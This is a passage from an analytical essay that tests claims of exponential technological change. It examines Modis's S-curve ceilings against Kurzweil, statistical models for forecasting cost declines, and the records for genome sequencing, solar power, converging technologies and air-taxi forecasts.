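Modis then uses that looser meaning himself to estimate ceilings. In 2006 he put the knee between 3% and 28% of the ceiling, and in 2012 between 7% and 13%. From the 2006 range he argued that supercomputers could improve less than a hundredfold after 2045 and would stop at around 10²⁵ operations per second, whereas Kurzweil forecast 10⁵⁰ and beyond. Modis's limit is weakly supported because it depends on the position of the knee, which he had just shown to be subjective.

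### Four fits

His examples are more useful than the knee. The clearest is cumulative oil production in the United States. An exponential fits the 92 years of good data from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic curve does. The two curves diverge only after 1951, when cumulative production was at about 20% of the ceiling.

World population from 1900 to 2009 also follows a logistic curve closely, with a ceiling of about 9 billion. The growth was clearly no longer exponential by the 1980s, though people often called it an explosion.

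Modis took the ceiling for transistors per processor from Gordon Moore's forecast, not from the data, so his graph shows what would happen if Moore was right. Because Moore expected three more doublings, Modis allowed at most an eightfold rise and constrained his curve to level off by the late 2020s.

The fourth fit is to the inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States. Kurzweil had called its growth exponential because of a high correlation. Modis objects that correlation is a poor test, because a nearly flat line and a nearly vertical one correlate perfectly. He prefers chi-square, which adds up the squared gaps between data and curve, scaled by the expected error. A lower score means a better fit, and the logistic curve scores 1,112 to the exponential's 3,250. Modis concludes that the economy was near the midpoint of its S-curve and that growth would slow progressively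 from 2013.

The comparison is evidence against a plain exponential, but weaker evidence for a ceiling. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic fit can never be worse than the best exponential one. If Modis used one figure a year since 1929, a good fit should also score about 80, and 1,112 is far above that. Growth can also slow in percentage terms without approaching a limit, as it does in an economy that adds the same amount every year.

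### Chains of S-curves

In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil repeats that each paradigm follows an S-curve while the price-performance of computing keeps growing from one paradigm to the next. He says he made this point in five sections of his book, which Modis, in his 2006 review, said he gave up reading at around page 150. Kurzweil argues that a ceiling for transistors limits only one paradigm, and that communications should be measured in bits per dollar rather than by the number of internet users. He dismisses GDP, population and nuclear power as irrelevant because they aren't information technologies.

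That rebuts much of Modis's evidence, though Kurzweil is not entirely fair about GDP, since he had charted its growth in the book himself. He also points out that better software can keep performance improving when hardware progress slows. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to that gain, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

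Modis had anticipated the argument about successive paradigms. He accepts that one S-curve often follows another, but says the whole chain follows a larger S-curve that also levels off. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Modis also expects slow periods between the waves.

Modis also offers a way to tell how far the larger curve has gone. In his model, the small curves last longest around the middle of the large one and get shorter towards both ends. A worker who loads computers onto lorries and sees the model names change three times as often as before could infer that the technology is about 87% exhausted. But the table behind this example is symmetrical, so the same life cycle also occurs at 13%. To rule that out, the worker would need to know that the longest life cycle had already passed.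 Oddly, Modis takes shorter gaps between products as a sign of exhaustion, but in his work on historical milestones he takes them as a sign of faster change.

Kurzweil and Modis agree that growth in computing has a limit, but disagree about how far away it is. Kurzweil accepts that physics sets a final limit, and estimates that trillions-fold improvement remains. At Epoch AI's recent rate of one doubling every 1.7 years, a trillionfold improvement would take about 68 years, so that limit wouldn't matter by 2045. Modis thinks a factor of about ten remains. Their estimates differ by eleven orders of magnitude, and neither argument settles the question. Past paradigm shifts don't guarantee another one, and a larger S-curve could be almost any size. Kurzweil's limit is also based on what matter and energy allow, which may be far more than engineers can build or customers will pay for.

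### How Modis's ceilings have held up

Modis has made at least one very good forecast. Using data up to 1988, when others were predicting catastrophe, he projected that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the United States. Its share leveled off near that figure around 1995, then declined as treatment improved.

His forecasts for the technologies in Kurzweil's book have done much worse.

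| Quantity | Modis's forecast in 2012 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor | At most 8 times the current number, or about 25 billion | 184 billion in a desktop processor (2025) |
| People using the internet, EU | Not much above 67% | 94% (2025) |
| People using the internet, outside the US and EU | 33% after ten years | At least 73% (2026) |

Modis's limit of 25 billion transistors is eight times the 3.1 billion in Poulson, an Intel processor due out in 2012 that he cited in support of his curve. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*, reports 336 billion in NVIDIA's new data-centre chip, or 13 times the limit. That chip is a graphics processor made from several pieces of silicon, so comparing it with Poulson overstates the growth. Apple's M3 Ultra, the desktop processor in the table, is more like Poulson. It joins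 two pieces of silicon, each with 92 billion transistors, nearly four times Modis's limit. The number of transistors per piece has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2012. Growth has slowed, as Modis expected, but it hasn't levelled off.

These numbers also undermine the seedling argument. Poulson, released in 2012, had less than 2% as many transistors as the M3 Ultra, but computers had already changed society by then.

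Modis was too early in declaring the internet boom over. He did so in *The end of the internet rush* (2005), when 68% of Americans, 45% of Europeans and 8% of people elsewhere were online. Seven years later, his own figure for people elsewhere had risen to 18%, and he repeated the forecast with higher ceilings. His new ceiling for the EU, 67%, was the level at the time. Official European figures put internet use at 67% in 2010 (Trading Economics, *Last internet use in last 3 months*, 2026) and 94% in 2025 (Eurostat, *Digital economy and society statistics*, 2026).

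The United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people are online, 76% of the world's population. The United States and the EU have about 800 million inhabitants between them. Even if all of them are online, so are 5.5 billion of the other 7.5 billion people, or 73%. In low-income countries the figure is 32%, almost the ceiling that Modis set for everyone outside the United States and the EU.

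He called these ceilings temporary and expected a new wave of growth once poorer countries had the infrastructure. But he expected about a decade of slow growth first, and that didn't happen. Mobile phones are probably a large part of the reason, and a curve fitted to the era of desktop computers could hardly have included them. According to ITU, 84% of people aged ten or over now own a mobile phone.

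Modis also argued that computing would stop far short of the levels Kurzweil forecast, mostly because people would no longer want more of it, just as drivers stopped demanding faster cars. Demand is still strong in 2026, when people are paying twice the list price for graphics cards.

### Dating the next milestone

Modis has also tried to measure change across all of history. He collected 302 turning points from 15 timelines and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all 28 are equally important, then

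change = constant / years until the next milestone

For example, he dates the Industrial Revolution to 223 years before 2000, modern physics to 100 years before and the cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy to 50 years before. The gap to the next milestone is 123 years for the Industrial Revolution and 50 years for modern physics, so modern physics counts as two and a half times as much change. That ratio comes entirely from the dates and the assumption that the milestones are equally important.

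He then fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the amount of change per milestone. The exponential predicted the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year. The logistic, which uses the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve, predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078. It fitted only slightly better, which Modis called a weak argument in its favour. He also acknowledged that one timeline was his own guesses and another was a homework assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

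In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis later revisited these predictions with twenty more years of history. The milestones that an exponential trend implied for 2008, 2015 and 2018 hadn't appeared. The logistic trend still pointed to a milestone in about 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He took this as confirmation that the idea of a Singularity was unnecessary.

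The missing milestones count against the steepest extrapolation, in which each gap is about half the one before, so the curve reaches infinity in the early 2020s. Kurzweil's rule that the rate of progress doubles every decade never produces an infinity, so the test has little bearing on 2045. The missing milestones also count against an S-curve with a higher ceiling that Modis considered in his 2006 review, which also put the next milestone in 2008, 13.4 years after 1995.

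*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the milestone forecast for 2033. That forecast was ten years too late, but it was still closer than the exponential, which was 14 years too early. However, AI came 28 years after the internet, which had come 45 years after the previous milestone, so by Modis's own measure change was still speeding up. He has refitted the curve to 14 milestones in human history, using some new sources (including a list from ChatGPT that he checked and edited), and now expects the next milestone in 2050–2052 instead of 2078.

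These results depend heavily on what counts as a milestone. In 2012 Modis was sceptical when an acquaintance told him that Facebook was as important as the internet. His 2025 list combines AI, big data and social media into a single milestone dated 2023. If he had listed social media separately, he could reasonably have dated it to around 2009, and one of the exponential's predictions would have been correct.

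Modis's latest paper, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), is more cautious than his earlier chapter "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen". He describes the milestones as a rough guide and says it is an open question whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

### What a fitted curve can decide

Fitting a curve to the data can show that growth has stopped being exponential, as it eventually did for American oil. Until the curve visibly bends, the fit can give a minimum height for the ceiling but not a maximum, because all sufficiently high ceilings produce the same early curve.

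Modis supplied the best illustration himself. He fitted a second logistic curve to world population, this time using estimates from the year 0 to 2000, and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700. His fit to the twentieth century gives about 9 billion. One method applied to one quantity thus produced two answers that differ by a factor of nearly 200, depending on the period he chose. (He also writes that the population has reached 23% of the higher ceiling, but 6 billion is about 0.3% of 1.75 trillion.)

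He gives the larger number an uncertainty of up to 75%, which is far too small to cover the gap. This kind of error estimate assumes that a single logistic curve describes the whole process and measures how much noise in the data could shift that curve. It can't allow for a new curve starting later. Modis suggests that both population figures could be right if growth levels off at 9 billion and then resumes over the following centuries. That may be true, but Kurzweil makes the same argument about computing.

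A forecaster needs information from outside the curve to put an upper limit on growth. Internet use can't exceed 100% of the population, so it must be near its ceiling in the EU. The size of atoms limits how far engineers can shrink a transistor. Calculations per dollar have no well-established limit close enough to matter by 2045. Hardware on sale in 2026 is well below Kurzweil's accelerating curve, but it is still improving exponentially, so it isn't evidence of an imminent ceiling.

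Knowing where growth will level off might not settle whether the Singularity happens, because growth could first pass the point needed for superhuman intelligence. In a comment printed with the 2012 chapter, Vernor Vinge wrote that the critical question is how much computing and what software such intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far.

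## How fast individual technologies have improved

Exponential improvement is common well beyond computing. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, gathered cost records for 62 technologies and found that costs fell roughly exponentially in chemicals and energy as well as in computer hardware. Even beer production follows a version of Moore's law, though a slower one. The promoters are right about the general pattern. But the word "exponential" says little about how much a technology will change, because that depends on the rate:

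| Improvement per year | Doubling time | Improvement after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.5-fold |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.7-fold |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 6.7-fold |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 38-fold |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 837-fold |

Most measured technologies belong in the upper rows of the table. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives rates for 66 of them. Five (transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) became cheaper by between 30% and 57% a year. A 30% fall in cost means the same money buys 43% more, so all five improved faster than the rate in the last row. Another 48, including solar panels, cars, polyester and milk, became cheaper by 1% to 11% a year. No technology in the sample had a rate between 11% and 30%. The other 13 showed no statistically significant decline in cost, and one of them, nuclear electricity, became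 about 14% more expensive each year.

These proportions don't describe technology as a whole, because Farmer and Lafond used whatever records they could find. About two-thirds of the series are for chemicals, and many of those come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972.

### Time or production

Nagy and colleagues tested whether time (Moore's law) or cumulative production (Wright's law) forecasts costs better. They also tested four other formulas that used annual production, a one-year lag or a combination of variables. To test a formula by hindcasting, they fitted it to each technology's data before a past date, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

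Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. One formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. The test gave Wright's law some advantage by supplying the actual later production, which a real forecast would also have to predict.

Wright's law and Moore's law perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by 20% every two years, or about 11% a year, which is the kind of constant decline Moore's law predicts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast was too high or too low, the other's was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount.

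The laws would give different forecasts if production grew more slowly, because only Wright's law makes costs depend on production. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, cite a partial test of this dependence, a study of military goods in the Second World War. It found that growing experience and a separate time trend each accounted for about half of the fall in costs. This is some evidence that progress depends on how much people make, so a forecast that extends a trend in time also assumes that demand will keep growing.

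### Putting a range on a forecast

A trend line doesn't tell anyone how wrong the forecast might be. Farmer and Lafond worked out a range by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift, μ, is the average change per year, and it is negative for a technology that gets cheaper. The shock, n, is random, with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so after a bad year, cost resumes its decline from the new, higher level. In a forecast based on an ordinary trend line, cost returns to the old path.

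To make a forecast, they take the average yearly change over the last m years and extend it τ years from the latest cost. Two kinds of error then build up. The shocks of the next τ years add τK² to the variance. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it averages only m past shocks. Its own variance is K²/m, and since the same mistake recurs every year, it adds τ²K²/m. Together,

variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

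The second term grows with the square of the horizon, so a short record is especially risky for a long forecast.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the 53 technologies that had become significantly cheaper. They went through each record year by year, using only the previous five yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, and produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each forecast error by the error size the formula predicted, which let them compare products as different as hard disks and milk on one scale.

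The errors widened with the horizon as expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond let a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the next year, which gives

variance = K²[−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

The value θ = 0.63 was chosen because it best matched the errors, so the match in overall size isn't independent evidence for the model. The match in shape is better evidence, since one value had to fit all 20 horizons.

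They then applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The previous 33 yearly changes gave μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. For ten years ahead, the middle forecast is 0.82 × exp(−1), or $0.30. The standard deviation of the logarithm comes to 0.73. Two standard deviations either way, which covers about 95% of outcomes, means multiplying or dividing by exp(1.46), or 4.3. The range for 2023 is therefore $0.07 to $1.29. The same calculation for other years gives:

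| Forecast for | Middle forecast per watt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55–1.01 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19–1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07–1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02–1.18 |

The middle forecast for the price of modules in 2030 is less than a fifth of the 2013 price, but there is still a 5% chance that they will cost more than they did in 2013.

Forecast ranges are even wider for the fast-improving technologies that promoters like best, though Kurzweil's fitted computing curve has no range. Farmer and Lafond found that the faster a technology improves, the more erratic its progress. Volatility, K, is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Suppose the natural logarithm of a technology's cost falls by 0.40 a year, with typical volatility for that speed and 33 years of data. The middle forecast is then a 55-fold improvement in ten years, and the 95% range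 is about 2.4-fold to nearly 1,300-fold.

The hindcasts may still make the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because Farmer and Lafond used the complete records to decide which technologies were improving. A forecaster in 1975 couldn't have known to exclude nuclear power. Progress was also somewhat slower than predicted at horizons beyond 11 years, though the data for those horizons are limited.

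More information doesn't necessarily improve forecasts of technological progress. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested models that predicted when the best available performance would next advance, with 2,393 predictions per model for 2005 to 2023. A model that used four measures of past advances did better in most years than one that also used twenty indicators about the products on the market. When the larger model gave advances a high probability, they happened less often than predicted.

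### Estimating speed from patents

Direct measurements of improvement rates exist for only a few dozen technologies. Singh and colleagues estimated rates for the rest from 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. They sorted 97% of the patents into 1,757 technology domains by combining two classification systems, one based mainly on function and the other on type of knowledge.

They then measured how central each domain's patents were in the network of citations, meaning how often a patent lies on a path of citations linking other patents. After correcting for a patent's age and field, they averaged the scores to get a number X between 0 and 1. In 30 technologies with measured performance, centrality had closely tracked the speed of improvement, and a regression on those 30 gave

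yearly rate = exp(6.22X − 4.97)

before a correction for working in logarithms. An X of 0.25 gives about 3% a year, 0.5 gives 15% and 0.75 gives 73%.

By this method, domains improve by 19% a year on average, but a few very fast ones pull the average up. More than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, and 83% by less than 25%. Only 201 domains, or 11%, improve faster than the 36.5% a year that Singh and colleagues give for integrated circuits. The slowest is mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, at 1.9%, and the fastest is network management for client-server software, at 229%. The number of patents in a domain explains only about 2% of the variation in speed, so the fast domains aren't simply the ones where people invent the most.

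The lowest and highest estimates should be treated with caution. An exponential function is always positive, so the formula can't identify a technology that has stalled or become more expensive. The highest estimate, 229%, means that performance more than triples every year. The 20 fastest domains all involve software, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that software performance has rarely been measured over long periods. The overall distribution is more believable than the extremes, partly because it resembles the one Farmer and Lafond got from actual costs.

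Better technology also doesn't always make the product cheaper. Oil and gas drilling improves 6.5% a year on the patent estimate. Yet *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) found that fossil fuels cost about the same as they did 140 years ago, after inflation. Drillers used up the easy deposits first, so they needed better methods just to keep prices level.

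### Genome sequencing

In *The Age of Programmable Biology*, Diamandis (2026) writes that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen 500,000-fold, from about $100 million in 2001 to roughly $200, which "makes Moore's Law look slow". (The same post announces an investment fund that he co-founded.)

The standard series comes from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the US agency that paid for much of the sequencing. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, print it in full. It starts at $95,263,072 in September 2001 and ends at $562 in May 2022, a fall of about 170,000-fold. A doubling every two years would have given about 1,300-fold over that time, so Diamandis is right about the period as a whole. But most of the fall happened within four years:

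| Period | Cost per genome | Fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 13-fold | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 – October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 923-fold | 5 months |
| October 2011 – May 2022 | $7,743 to $562 | 14-fold | 2.8 years |

The sudden drop followed the series' switch in January 2008 to machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once. If the pace of 2007–2011 had continued for another four years, a genome would have cost $8 in October 2015, instead of the recorded $1,245. Since 2011 sequencing has improved more slowly than Moore's law.

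Diamandis gives no source for his $200, which is probably a different kind of price from the official figures. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* says the official series includes labour, administration, equipment and overheads, but leaves out quality control and most data analysis. Companies often count fewer costs. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* explains that the industry's "$1,000 genome" covered only the chemicals. Dividing an official figure for 2001 by a commercial one for 2026 may therefore exaggerate the fall. If the two are comparable, the cost has halved about every three years since 2022, much as it did in the preceding decade. Prices are still falling. In October, *The $60 genome and the commoditization of NGS* (Vilella, 2026) reported that Ultima Genomics had announced a $60 genome.

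The measured improvement depends as much on the unit as on the price used. NHGRI calculates its cost per genome from the cost of a million DNA letters. It assumed that a laboratory had to read each part of the genome six times with the old machines but 30 times with most of the new ones, which read shorter fragments. The cost per letter fell about 850,000-fold, well above Diamandis's figure, but the cost per usable genome fell only a fifth as much because of the extra reads.

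### Computing, solar power and batteries

Computing has improved quickly for much longer than sequencing did. Epoch AI's recent doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips amounts to 50% more computing per dollar each year. In Farmer and Lafond's older records, a dollar bought about 65% more transistors and 57% more memory each year. The comparison is rough because it sets transistors and memory against AI calculations, but it gives no sign that progress is speeding up. However, Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computers over longer spans found faster-than-exponential improvement, and they suggest that a constant rate may hold only for 50 years or less. Those findings support Kurzweil's reading of the twentieth century, though current hardware has fallen far below his curve.

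Solar modules cost $256 per watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 the inflation-adjusted price had fallen by a factor of 2,330. Since 1980 the price has fallen by about 10% a year, and Way and colleagues found similar long-run rates for wind power and batteries up to 2020. All three meet Azhar's definition of an exponential technology only narrowly, and they improve far more slowly than computer chips.

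Even a 10% annual fall in cost was much faster than official models projected. Way and colleagues compared 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams, whose work informs international climate policy, with the actual cost of solar power systems between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, while the actual fall was 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate and $54 at 6%, but it actually cost about $20.

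One cause was that modellers imposed limits by hand. Many models set a minimum cost for solar, and real costs repeatedly fell below it. Modellers also limited how fast solar could spread, although solar generation had grown by 44% a year for three decades. A forecast published in 2010 that simply applied Wright's law was much more accurate than any of the official projections. This is the best evidence for the promoters' complaint that experts underestimate exponential trends.

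Farmer and Lafond report that experts also erred in the other direction, underestimating US nuclear costs by a factor of about three for several decades. Following the measured trend would have improved the forecasts in both cases, since solar costs were falling and nuclear costs were rising.

Way and colleagues used a version of Wright's law with error ranges to estimate the cost of replacing fossil fuels by about 2050. They estimated about an 80% chance that this would be cheaper than keeping the present system, with an expected saving of $5 trillion to $12 trillion, depending on the discount rate. This is a serious argument for cheaper energy, and it doesn't depend on a Singularity. The uncertainty is still large. In the same scenario, the 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. Power lines and other equipment add to the cost, and for lack of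 good data, Way and colleagues assumed that the unit cost of electricity networks wouldn't fall.

### How the choice of examples misleads

Computing, sequencing and solar power became favourite examples after they had improved enormously, so they can't be used to estimate what share of new technologies will do the same. That estimate would require choosing technologies before knowing how they turned out, and including the failures.

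The fast improvers are also concentrated in computing and communications. These fields make up a tenth of the domains in the patent study, and 61% of their domains improve faster than integrated circuits, compared with about 6% of the rest. This fits Diamandis and Kotler's explanation that a technology improves faster once engineers can express it in code. But adding software to a machine doesn't make the whole machine improve as fast as the software. Singh and colleagues estimate that software for controlling combustion engines improves by 176% a year and the engines themselves by 14%.

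Medicine is a more important exception because the forecasts of much longer lives depend on it. The patent-based estimate of improvement is 7.1% a year for the main group of pharmaceuticals and 5.6% for a large biotechnology domain that covers making and detecting biological molecules. Cheap sequencing gives drug developers more data, but they still have to find a treatment and test it on people.

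Even within one technology, the rate of improvement depends on what people measure. Airliners cruise at about the same speed as they did in the 1960s, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend in aircraft speed would have been badly wrong. Unit costs, by contrast, can understate progress. Farmer and Lafond's records do so for consumer goods because they count a television as one television, however much better the picture has become.

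A forecast also depends on the starting date of the trend it extends. *From Sputnik to Starship* estimates that putting a kilogram into orbit costs about $3,800 today and forecasts $300 by 2040. Its central scenario extends the growth in launches since 2010, when progress appears to have sped up. If cumulative payload grows by the assumed 13.3% a year, costs must fall by roughly 60% with each doubling to reach $300, three times the 20% in the earlier example of Wright's law. The study also includes a more conservative scenario based on 30 years of growth.

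## Whether technologies speed each other up by converging

Most technologies improve slowly when measured one at a time. Diamandis and Kotler argue that the fast ones are now converging, so that together they change the world much faster than any single trend suggests. But people use "convergence" for three different claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
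| Combination: one product uses several technologies | A single product that works |
| Spillover: progress in one field speeds up research in another | Faster progress in the second field after the new tool arrives, compared with similar fields that didn't get it |
| Merger: all fields become one accelerating process | Most fields speeding up together, with links between distant fields becoming more common or more productive |

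It is easy to show that technologies can be combined. In *We Are as Gods*, Diamandis and Kotler describe a trial of their favourite example, the retinal implant, which improved the sight of 32 legally blind patients from 20/450 to 20/160 on average. They call this the difference between seeing darkness and seeing faces. The patients clearly benefited, but the result doesn't show that any technology is developing faster.

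Combining technologies causes acceleration only if one of them raises the growth rate of another, which is the spillover claim. Without that effect, suppose a device's performance is the product of two technologies, one improving by 10% a year and the other by 40%. The device improves by 54% a year (1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54), which is faster than either, but its doubling time stays fixed. Costs add instead of multiplying, so the decline in a device's total cost slows over time if some parts get cheaper faster than others. Take a $100 device with $50 of electronics that get 30% cheaper each year and $50 of other parts that get 2% cheaper. Its cost falls by 16% in the first year but only about 3% in the tenth, when the other parts make up nearly all the remaining cost.

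The claim that separate fields will merge is the most ambitious and the hardest to test. *Convergence Platforms* (2013), a chapter in a follow-up to an American report on convergence, predicts that the greatest benefits will come from the "convergence of all fields of science". Diamandis and Kotler write that the pace of change is accelerating 233% faster than in 2010. Their chapter doesn't name the trends behind that figure or give a unit for the pace of change.

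### The official version

The American report *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002) came out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Commerce held in December 2001. The workshop covered nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). The report's editors, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, argued for a new unity of science, on the grounds that researchers could trace almost everything down to the scale of atoms and molecules.

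The promises included direct links between brains and machines that would transform factory work, control cars and "ensure military superiority". One contributor imagined a new sense that would let people absorb a book quickly and have its contents ready for use.

The European Commission responded by convening 25 experts. *Converging Technologies* (Nordmann, 2004) sets out their conclusions and defines converging technologies as technologies and bodies of knowledge that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". "Enable each other" describes spillover. For example, nanotechnology gives biologists new probes and sensors, biology gives nanotechnologists mechanisms for moving molecules to a target, and computers let both groups model their work.

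Diamandis and Kotler leave out the second half. The European experts thought that convergence always involves somebody choosing a goal, so governments and citizens should help choose it. They suggested treating obesity or processing natural language as goals, and wanted a strict line between European research and military ambitions. They also wanted social scientists to work alongside the engineers from the start. Some Americans hoped to engineer the mind itself, but the Europeans preferred engineering *for* the mind, such as designing surroundings that help people make better decisions.

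The experts also doubted some of the technical promises. An artificial leg built by someone who knew very little about anatomy or walking would be a bad leg. The experts thought some plans for enhancing cognition had the same problem, because their proponents underestimated how complex cognition is. They warned that faith in a future technological fix could make people complacent about cutting pollution now.

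Both programmes influenced policy debates more than laboratory research. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of CONTECS, an EU-funded project on converging technologies, says that people often mistook the American workshop for a major official initiative. People also came to see the European concept as the EU's official approach, and it inspired further studies, mainly in ethics and technology assessment. But the idea was still not very visible in the natural sciences and engineering.

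In the United States, the word "convergence" survived in the names of funding programmes. Bainbridge (2025), in *The Future of Worker Enhancement*, traces NSF's Growing Convergence Research programme, which received about $53 million between 2018 and 2021, back to the 2002 report. NSF's Convergence Accelerator gave 43 teams just under $1 million each in its first round and chose nine of them for further funding. Those nine projects included a database on urban flooding, open access to court records and augmented-reality training for factory workers. They sound useful, but they are ordinary interdisciplinary research and come nowhere near letting people absorb whole books quickly. Bainbridge also complains that social science mostly played a supporting role, not a critical one, in a related NSF programme on the future of work, which is what the Europeans had wanted to avoid.

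The National Science Foundation's *NSF Convergence Accelerator* funding notice was archived in June 2025. The older programme continued after that. Arizona State University's *Growing Convergence Research (GCR)* page lists a February 2026 deadline for proposals, with grants of $1.2 million to $2.4 million.

Roco is much more positive about the results. His *Convergence Research for Universal Processes* (2024) counts about thirty visionary ideas in the 2002 report and says that most are now "in development" or have become reality. "In development" is a very generous category, since it covers anything that somebody is working on. He counts smartphones and AI systems as the successors to one of the ideas, a personal adviser. They would support the strategy only if it made them arrive sooner, and he doesn't compare their arrival with what would have happened without it.

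Roco also gives a formula for how well a convergence process works:

I = kS²O/T³

I is an innovation index, S is the number of components brought together, O is the number of opportunities that result and T is the time the process takes. If k and O stay the same, doubling the number of components quadruples the index, and halving the time multiplies it by eight. Roco doesn't derive these exponents in the 2024 entry or fit them to data. He also lets k vary with S and with outside circumstances, so the formula could fit almost any result.

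### The air taxis

Diamandis and Kotler open *The Future Is Faster Than You Think* (2020) with a chapter called *Convergence*. Its main example is the flying car, by which they mean an electric air taxi that takes off vertically. They ask why such aircraft became possible in the late 2010s after a century of failed attempts.

Their explanation is quite good. A helicopter has one huge rotor, which is loud, and its failure is disastrous. Several small rotors would be quieter, and the aircraft could land safely if one or two of them stopped, but petrol engines are too heavy for this design. Light electric motors solved that problem. Engineers designed them with the help of machine learning, new materials and 3D printing, partly because of demand for drones. No pilot can adjust a dozen motors many times a second, so a computer does it, using sensors that had become cheap because of smartphones.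 Electric cars and solar power created the demand for better batteries.

This is a plausible case of spillover, and Wright's law helps to explain it. When phone makers buy millions of sensors, cumulative production rises and sensors become cheaper for aircraft makers too. But Diamandis and Kotler went on to conclude that "the wait is over", and the dates they reported haven't held up well:

| Forecast | Position in November 2026 |
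|---|---|
| Uber demonstrates its service in 2020 and runs it fully in Dallas and Los Angeles by 2023 | Missed; Uber sold its air-taxi division to Joby Aviation in 2020 |
| People order an air taxi as easily as an Uber by "2027 or so" | Joby and its rival Archer hope to carry their first US passengers in 2027 |
| Air taxis could be a major form of transport by 2030 | Still open, but very unlikely |

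The first row was Uber's target, which Diamandis and Kotler repeated without much doubt. The other two rows are their own forecasts. In November, Ryan reported in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (2026) that Joby had given up its plan to carry passengers before the end of 2026. Joby still has to complete company flight tests and train government pilots before those pilots can evaluate the aircraft for certification. Archer hasn't yet completed a piloted switch from vertical to forward flight.

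Dubai is closer to launching an air taxi service. *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service* (Browning, 2026) reports that the buildings for the first route are ready and the staff are trained. The trip from the airport to Dubai Marina should take less than 10 minutes, compared with about 35 by road. However, the aircraft still needs approval. *Dubai targets first half of 2027 for commercial air taxi launch* (Christou, 2026) reports that the city hopes to start with two aircraft in the first half of 2027.

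The Dubai Marina site can handle up to 84,000 passengers a year. Uber wanted each of its large "skyports" to handle 4,000 an hour, a rate that would reach 84,000 in 21 hours.

In *We Are as Gods*, published in April 2026, Diamandis and Kotler nevertheless say that flying-car companies are "operational" in the Middle East and Asia, and refer to commercial operations. That was premature for Dubai, where Joby had made only test and demonstration flights. The claim is better supported in Asia, where China licensed two operators in 2025 to carry paying passengers in small pilotless aircraft made by EHang.

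Joby has flown piloted aircraft in Dubai since June 2025, so the technologies did combine. But Joby still has to satisfy regulators that the aircraft are safe and build enough of them, and progress on these tasks doesn't follow an exponential curve in computing.

Delays like this are to be expected, because a product that depends on several things has to wait for the slowest of them. If four requirements each have an 80% chance of being met by some date, and the chances are independent, the chance that all four are met is 41%. Digital Trends describes a scenario from the same book in which people commute from Cleveland to New York in about an hour by 2028, using self-driving cars, Uber's air taxis and Hyperloop, a proposed system of pods travelling through near-vacuum tubes. Uber has left the air-taxi business, and Hyperloop One, the best-known company developing the tubes, closed in 2023.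 Diamandis and Kotler treat each additional technology as a reason to expect faster change, but each one that a product needs can also delay it.

### Are combinations becoming more common?

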